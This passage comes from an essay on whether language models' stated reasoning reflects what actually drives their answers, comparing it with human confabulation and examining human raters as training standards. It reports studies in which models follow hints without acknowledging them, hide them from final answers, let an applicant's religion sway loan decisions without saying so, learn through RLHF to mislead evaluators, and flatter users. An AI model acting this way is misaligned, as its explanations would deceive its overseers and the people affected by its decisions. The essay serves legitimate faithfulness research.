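| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a looser method that began with a keyword search, which put the acknowledgement rate for the professor hint at 97% rather than 54%. A model can mention the professor and still present its answer as the result of independent analysis. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered the word pairs but gave other reasons for naming Tide.

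Young also found that models mentioned the hint more often in their chains of thought than in the final answers that users read. By a keyword count, about 88% of the chains mentioned it, but only 29% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer naturally omits most of the reasoning before it. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

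Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirty models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every model still followed some wrong hints, so the test remained useful, although Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints any more. All thirty were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them.

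Part of the gap between correct and wrong hints arises because a model that switches to the correct answer may have worked it out itself, just as some students would have named Tide anyway. When the researchers asked the same questions again without hints, models sometimes got them right, and dropping those questions reduced the median gap to 19 points. The low figures for GPT-5.6 are hard to interpret because OpenAI releases only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions.

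The choice of judge probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice Chen's. When Redwood Research used an older model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the result was close to Chen's, but a newer model rated the same texts as much more faithful. An automated system ran these experiments under the direction of a researcher, who estimates about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

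Hints of this kind are artificial, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models did not mention in ordinary decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They changed one feature of an application at a time and recorded which decisions changed. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for rejecting one was the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts.

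One such pair is weak evidence, because a model's decisions can vary for other reasons. But over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning mentioned religion only 12% of the time. This closely resembles Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner's experiment on college applications, though the direction of the effect was often different. In hiring, all the gender and race effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favoured women or Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 points.

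### Answers that come before the reasoning

A cue can influence an answer at any point, so these studies do not show when the model reached its answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside five small models just before they began to write. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

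A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Cox and his colleagues averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers and subtracted the average of those that preceded "no" answers, which gave them a direction from "no" to "yes". They then scored new questions by how closely the model's activations pointed in that direction before it had written any reasoning. On most tasks, a question the model went on to answer "yes" scored higher than one it went on to answer "no" more than 90% of the time. The figure was lower for logical deduction (69% to 88%), where writing out the steps helped the models most.

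The answers that could be predicted early were more like strong leanings than final decisions. Deleting the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers on one task in every model.

Cox and his colleagues next added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. This often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. In its reasoning, the steered model sometimes invented a fact. For example, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence seem plausible. At other times it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Stronger steering also made the text less coherent.

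The researchers knew the real cause of the answer, as in the split-brain experiment, but could not tell how often this happens without interference. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected that answer directly. With one reasoning model, the researchers could predict some answers early but rarely change them.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the answer readable from the activations with the answer another model could infer from the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the activations revealed the answer long before the text did. On graduate-level science questions, the delay was shorter, and in DeepSeek-R1 there was almost none. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the internal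 answer had also shifted, so they were not just for show.

Writing out reasons for an answer already reached is dangerous when that answer is wrong, but it is not necessarily a fault, either in models or in people who solve the bat-and-ball puzzle at once. Cox and colleagues add that a model with limited computing time gains little by working out again what it can already answer.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined that danger in three small models. They first had each model answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They measured how undecided it was with a normalised form of entropy:

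H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n options. The result is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model gives one option 100%. With four options, the result is about 0.12 if the model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each.

The researchers looked most closely at how Mistral-7B answered common-sense questions. When the model strongly favoured one answer at the start, its reasoning was shorter, focused on that answer, gave fewer reasons to reject the others, and usually supported its original choice. When it was confident in a wrong answer at the start, its final answer tended to be wrong too. Reasoning did not improve its overall accuracy on these questions (71% without reasoning, 69% with it), but raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 22% to 34%.

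Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It can occur without any wish for a particular answer, and much of it may be reasonable, since a model that can already produce the right answer needs less reasoning to reach it. The correlations also use averages over groups of questions, which can make a link look stronger than it is for single questions. The failure to recover from confident mistakes is better evidence of a problem than short explanations.

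Barez and colleagues also describe a study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model's internal activity estimated the size of the sum, using stored patterns for numbers of roughly that size. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. This resembles the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson described, since someone who had never observed the calculation could have given it.

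### Explaining an answer supplied by someone else

AI developers routinely have models justify answers supplied to them, much as Evans and Wason did with people. They often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they show a model the question and answer and have it write the steps in between. They then train other models on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that the trained models will later have to reason without seeing the answer.

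An obvious remedy, telling the writing model not to reveal the answer until the end, reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer but made the reasoning depend on the answer more. Peng and colleagues measured this dependence by how much easier each next word was to predict for a model that could see the answer than for one that could not. They compare the result to people who are told not to think of something and must keep it in mind to avoid it, but their measurements do not establish what causes the dependence.

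Changing the procedure worked better. The researchers had the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any values, and then follow it. This reduced the dependence, according to all three of their measures. Models trained on a refined version scored up to 10 points higher on tests than models trained on the reasoning that hid the answer. Similarly, asking people to consider the opposite had worked better than telling them to be fair.

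In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses, and on some trials the next page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the swaps. Wu then had fifteen language models compare responses, calmly told each one that it had picked the other response, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

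Models seem much better at this than people, but they could reread their original choices and reasons in the conversation, while the people had only their memories. When Wu kept each model's choice in the conversation but left out its reasons, four of the fifteen models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models caught nearly every error in both conditions. A low acceptance rate is therefore evidence only that a model can consult a record, not that it otherwise knows how it chose.

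### Describing one's own preferences

In all these experiments, an explanation could go wrong only by leaving something out or making something up. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead measured how accurately models can describe what drives their choices. Their co-author Adam Morris also led the study of people choosing homes and films.

Researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each with one type of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then fitted weights to the models' new choices and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed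 each attribute. The models never saw their choices while describing their weights, so they could not work out the weights from those choices.

Some models then received extra training, in which they saw the correct weights for some characters and had to report them for others. The table gives the correlation between reported and fitted weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, without the invented preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
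| Reports of invented preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about new characters, with no invented preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models served as outside observers, and their guesses of the weights were almost useless. This is a strong control because the weights were random, so common sense could not suggest them. The control is weaker for the new characters, whose tastes came from the model's own assumptions, because an outside observer might also guess what Jean Valjean, for example, would want from a breakfast cereal.

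Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the best human figure, about 0.80, from Morris's study of homes. The numbers are close but measure different things. Morris calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, while Plunkett's team calculated one correlation across 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice. The people were describing choices they had just made, without any training in doing so. The models answered on behalf of fictional characters, could not see the choices they were describing, and reached 0.75 only after training on correct reports.

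A model could also reach the correlation of 0.75 without knowing how much each attribute mattered. If the weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, someone who knew only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and gave every weight the same size, would score about 0.87. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect at all, because learning a preference from examples may itself give a model the ability to describe it.

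As with people, even an accurate report of weights can leave out what influenced them, such as a loan applicant's religion.

### Whether more capable models give more faithful reasons

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues reported that altering the chain of thought often affected larger models' answers less than smaller models' answers, which suggested that larger models might depend less on their written reasoning. A model that has learned more needs to work out less in writing. Boppana and colleagues' finding fits this, because on general-knowledge questions they could read the answer earlier in larger models.

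The results differ on tasks that a model can't do without writing. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had 25 models track four letters in four boxes as pairs of boxes swapped contents. Suppose the true order after some step is B A C D, and Xin changes the model's written record to C A B D. If the last instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on its record will answer C A D B, while one that has tracked the letters internally will answer B A D C.

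Without written steps, the most capable of these models did no better than chance once there were four or more swaps. With written steps, the smallest models in one family followed the altered record 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97% to 100% of the time. Part of the difference arose because weak models could not follow any record reliably. But among capable models, reliance on the record still increased with size when Xin considered only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards, and a larger model might track more swaps without written steps.

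A model can rely on its written steps without disclosing everything that influenced them. In Young's study, model size explained only about 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged hints. Accuracy seems to matter more. A calculation from Young's figures gives a correlation of about 0.69 between a model's accuracy without hints and how often it acknowledges them. With only twelve models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. GPT-5.6 is also a clear exception to any rule that newer and better models disclose more.

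More capable models therefore do not give consistently more or less faithful reasons than less capable ones. They depend more on their written steps when a task requires such steps, but they can answer more questions without writing any. Whether a model mentions a hint seems to depend mainly on how its developers trained it and on the kind of hint.

### How far the comparison with people goes

People and language models can both give fluent, plausible explanations that leave out or misstate what caused their answers. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success (2026)* suggests that models may show a "structural analog of confabulation". This wording is suitably cautious because it compares explanations and their causes without assuming that a model believes anything.

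Post-hoc rationalisation also requires a distorting factor and sincere acceptance of the reasons. Many of the hints are not distorting factors. A Stanford professor's opinion, for example, is evidence, so a model that follows it may be reasoning well but failing to acknowledge it. The loan decisions are closer to rationalisation, since religion has no bearing on whether someone can repay a debt. But it is unclear what it would mean for a model to accept a reason sincerely, and none of these experiments tested for it.

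They also don't show that models have a self-image to protect. Unlike the shoppers, who denied that position had affected them, models readily admit fault. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)*, six leading models misjudged writers' ages and then had to explain their mistakes. Their explanations cited the text or the set-up as the cause in only 4 of 603 sessions. Yet the model that described the underlying bias most fluently was also the most affected by it, so its admission was no better a guide to its judgement than a denial would have been.

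Models also give up positions that a person with a reputation to defend might keep. When Wu correctly reminded models of their choice but pressed them to change it, the typical model did so 91% of the time. Training may have made models tend to agree with users, and this tendency could bias their reasoning much as a wish does in Kunda's account. To test that, researchers would have to vary which answer pleases the user while ensuring that the user's preference is no evidence about which answer is right. Thaler did something similar with people's politics.

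## Human judgement as the standard for machine reasoning

Researchers use people as a standard for language models in three ways. They treat people's verdicts as correct answers, for instance when a developer trains a chatbot on human choices between two responses. They treat people's explanations as examples of good reasoning for a model to imitate. They also use people's test scores as a baseline for judging a model's performance.

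### Verdicts, explanations and baselines

Raters' verdicts need to be accurate if they are used as correct answers, and mistakes that all raters share are especially harmful. Whether raters can explain their verdicts matters much less. Someone who correctly picks the better of two responses and then invents a reason has still supplied a correct label.

Whether it matters that an explanation was constructed after the fact depends on what the reader wants from it. A proof can be valid even if its author guessed the result first and found the steps afterwards, so a reader who only wants a sound argument can ignore how it was found. But a customer who asks why a bank refused her a loan wants to know what produced the decision, and an invented reason doesn't tell her that, however sensible it sounds. A model that learned to explain itself by imitating people would learn to give the kinds of reasons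 people give, which Nisbett and Wilson found were often the ones any observer would guess.

When researchers use human scores as a baseline, human error is acceptable because it is part of what they are measuring. They don't ask participants for reasons, so invented reasons do no harm. The baseline does depend on who took the test and under what conditions.

Some tasks need no human verdict. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Tests can show whether code runs, and events settle forecasts. Nothing comparable settles whether an act is wrong, a policy is fair or an essay is good. Even when a field has clear outcomes, they may not show how good the work was. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) points out that a strong legal brief can lose because of unfavourable facts or an unsympathetic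 judge.

### What sways raters

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Anything that influences the raters' choices can therefore affect how the chatbot writes.

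Position influenced the shoppers choosing stockings, but it seems to make little difference when people judge models' responses. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from a French government website where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models. The model labelled A won 49.9% of the time. Language models acting as judges are more sensitive to position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, the two responses were swapped and the judges kept the same verdict only 62% to 70% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging.

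Length seems to matter more. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer response won 72% of 999 votes. But longer responses may be more complete, and better models may write more. After controlling for which model wrote each response and for its other measured features, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a response one standard deviation longer than usual relative to its rival had 8% higher odds of winning. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than usual relative to its rival had 11% higher odds. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%.

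Raters also trust a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers with expert annotators and found that the crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the effect of training a model on human feedback. On one question-answering task, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the training, although the model had not improved at the task. These experiments used older models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

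The evidence that raters prefer agreeable responses is weaker than many researchers have assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far responses agreed with the user in three collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right.

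The collections differed most when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, where the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages, so they may have wanted to hear that they were right. This is only a guess, because the collections also used different questions and instructions. But it fits with *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people who received flattering, agreeable replies rated them higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were surer that they were in the right.

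### Repeated judgements and stated reasons

A rater's choice is a poor standard if she would choose differently a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared pairs of responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. Judgements that one response was only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing models.

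Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When one person rated two differently worded versions of the same request, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Carelessness may explain some of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so developers can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

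Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, so the limits of the scale may account for part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. They also don't show that the verdicts were better without the inconsistent raters.

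People judge more consistently on less contentious questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. No rating changed by more than one point.

Raters' written reasons are a poor guide to their choices. Wu's participants missed most of the swapped responses, and Wu also examined the reasons they gave for them. One participant had chosen a response which explained that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Other people's reasons still fitted the response they had chosen, or were too vague to fit either. Nine people never objected to a swap but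 described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, much as Grassi's participants had.

Wu argues that choice blindness threatens the data used to train models. But rating websites normally record the choice a person makes and don't swap it afterwards, so failing to notice a swap doesn't corrupt the label. The experiment is better evidence against checking labels by reading the reasons people give, because a developer who did so would have found reasonable-sounding arguments for responses that people had rejected.

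People's reasons and verdicts can also change independently of each other without any trick. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives examples from annotators who judged whether a statement was true, false or undecided, based on a text in one task and a picture in the other. In one example, the annotator called a statement false both times, but for different reasons. In another, the annotator gave the same reason both times, that nothing established whether the scene was in Colorado, but changed the verdict from undecided to false.

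*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied how raters reach a choice by blurring the text and having 300 people reveal it with a mouse as they read. Raters often skipped the later parts of responses. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned last to their eventual choice. Mouse movements can't show whether they were making a final check or had already decided and were looking for support.

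### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Researchers often judge the quality of human labels by how well raters agree. Suppose raters answer 100 questions with two options each. A cue such as a confident tone misleads every rater on 20 of them. On the other 80, each rater is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

Each rater is right on 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the questions. Two raters always agree on the 20 misleading questions, because both are wrong. On the other 80, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Overall they agree on

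0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.905 = 92.4%

of the questions. Now suppose that a model is right 95% of the time on all 100 questions, with mistakes unrelated to the raters'. On the misleading questions, it matches a rater only when it is wrong, so its overall agreement with a rater is

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.905 = 73.4%

A second model has learned the raters' shared error and is otherwise as accurate as they are. It matches a rater 92.4% of the time, so it scores much higher than the first model even though it is much less accurate.

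| | Right answers | Match with one rater | Match with the majority of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 95% | 73.4% | 76.9% |
| Model that shares the raters' error | 76% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

Adding raters doesn't solve the problem. A majority vote of five raters is right on 79.9% of the questions, a little better than one rater, but no number of raters can get above 80%. The less accurate model also keeps its 19-point lead.

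Real comparisons are open to the same doubt. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders on tasks from 14 published studies, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, they averaged 0.61 with one another, and all but one of the models agreed with people at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. One would expect these scores if the models were as accurate as people, but also if they had learned people's shared mistakes.

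The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Wu trained small reward models on human choices after reversing 30% of the labels. When Wu chose those labels at random, the model's preferences changed on about 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the closest comparisons, where raters are probably least sure, they changed on about 40%. A developer might not notice even a fair amount of random error, because reversing 10% of labels lowered the model's accuracy on the usual test by less than one point.

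### How researchers measure human baselines

A claim that a model outperforms people depends on how well the people were able to do. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests with questions about images. Fifty-two of the papers had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

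Kang and colleagues then gave people 960 two-choice questions from ten of these tests under different conditions. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, before they knew the question, were right 67% of the time. Those who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first group but only 6 beat the second.

Published human scores can be hard to reproduce. On one test, which asks about small details in large images, the published score was 99%, but Kang's participants scored only 61% even under the best conditions. They answered a sample of the questions in a different format and could not zoom in, so many of them probably couldn't see the details. Their score is therefore weak evidence about whether people reason worse than a model.

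The answer key can also be at fault. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average across nine tests. A key that most people disagree with is the wrong standard for testing whether a model responds as people do. If the test is meant to measure correct reasoning, either the people or the key could be wrong.

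*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same instructions and tools as the model. This would make baselines easier to compare, but an average adult is the wrong baseline for a model that will do a lawyer's work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, accordingly asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, and what qualifications those people had.

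### The case for relying on people

Many human errors average out when judgements are pooled. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers compared the results in pairs. In single comparisons, the lawyers chose the work of higher intended quality only 66.9% of the time. But when the researchers pooled the lawyers' choices on each task, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

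However, pooling cannot remove a preference that the lawyers share. The better work was usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which piece was longer in 300 further pairs and had lawyers judge them. The results suggested that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. Yang and colleagues caution that this need not be a bias, because thorough legal work often takes more words.

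A second argument comes from Mercier and Sperber's theory that people evaluate other people's arguments more fairly than they produce their own. Someone rating a model's argument did not write it and usually has no reputation at stake, so people may reason at their best when rating. This is less likely when the rater already has an opinion. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reports that people found bad arguments about topics such as cannabis, immigration and nuclear power harder to recognise when they agreed with the conclusion. In nine of ten sets of arguments, people's attitudes predicted their ratings better than their cognitive ability did. However, cognitive ability did help people reject bad arguments for their own view.

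Finally, some questions are about human reactions themselves. If a developer wants to know whether readers find an explanation clear or a joke funny, the readers' reactions settle it, and no outside fact could show that they were all wrong. The developer must still ask about the quality that matters for the purpose, because a rating of how comforting a reply feels is good evidence about comfort but poor evidence about whether the advice will help. Moral questions are harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether a moral verdict can be wrong if everyone shares it. But an individual's verdict is a poor standard if it changes when someone rewords the question.

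### Practical safeguards

Some safeguards keep individual errors from all favouring the same option. When every shopper sees the stockings in the same order, position favours the same pair each time. Varying the order between shoppers doesn't remove the effect, but spreads it across the pairs. Varying the order of chatbot responses takes little effort, so it makes sense even though people who rate them show little position bias. It is more important when a language model is the judge, and testing both orders shows directly whether the verdict depends on position.

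Hiding the source of an answer is also common. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that voters can't judge a model by its reputation. Two studies give indirect evidence that labels matter. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* cites one in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same answer. In the other, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people estimated life expectancies and later saw two opinions. They gave more weight to an arbitrary figure labelled as their own than to their real estimate labelled as someone else's advice. Neither result shows how much hiding names improves ratings of chatbots.

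Statistical corrections for length and style have had disappointing results. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted their ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. But comparisons with other tests did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better, perhaps because the adjustment removed real differences in quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

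Raters should record a verdict before they read anyone's reasons, including the model's. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of various answers to common-sense questions on a scale from 1 to 5. One question was where someone without a car might listen to the radio in private, and the correct answer was a bedroom. People who first read a model's argument against a correct answer, for example that many people share a bedroom, rated that answer more than a point lower on average than people who read no argument. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point. Even arguments for correct answers lowered their ratings slightly, possibly because people start to doubt an obvious answer when they see it defended.

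This is good evidence that reading reasons first changes verdicts, but Palta and colleagues did not test whether recording a verdict first makes the final judgement more accurate. Recording one could lead raters to defend it, as Tetlock found people tended to do once they had stated a position. A rater could therefore give one verdict before reading the reasons and another afterwards, and the researchers could keep both.

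Asking raters some questions again, reworded or in a different order, can reveal unstable judgements even when nobody knows the right answer. It can't reveal shared errors, because raters who are always swayed by a confident tone will answer consistently. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) makes a similar point about models, which repeated their own judgements of scientific papers more reliably than people did but were not necessarily more accurate.

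Wu suggests having raters settle on explicit criteria before they choose, but did not test this, and Yang's results give some reason to doubt it would help. When the lawyers scored work against checklists written by legal experts, their pooled scores had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the intended order, compared with 0.91 for simple choices. The checklists may not have covered the qualities that the researchers varied, so better checklists might produce a higher correlation. Checklists also show which points a response gained or lost, which a simple choice does not.

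Where an outcome exists, grading against it is better than grading against raters' opinions. Forecasting tournaments have done this for years, and proof checkers do it for mathematics. If only part of a task has a checkable outcome, researchers can grade that part separately. A person may have to judge whether a policy is fair, but researchers can use official figures to check whether crime fell after the government adopted it. Researchers can also add questions with known answers to a set that otherwise has none. These would reveal raters who are careless or easily misled by length or a confident tone, but they could not reveal a moral error that all the raters share.
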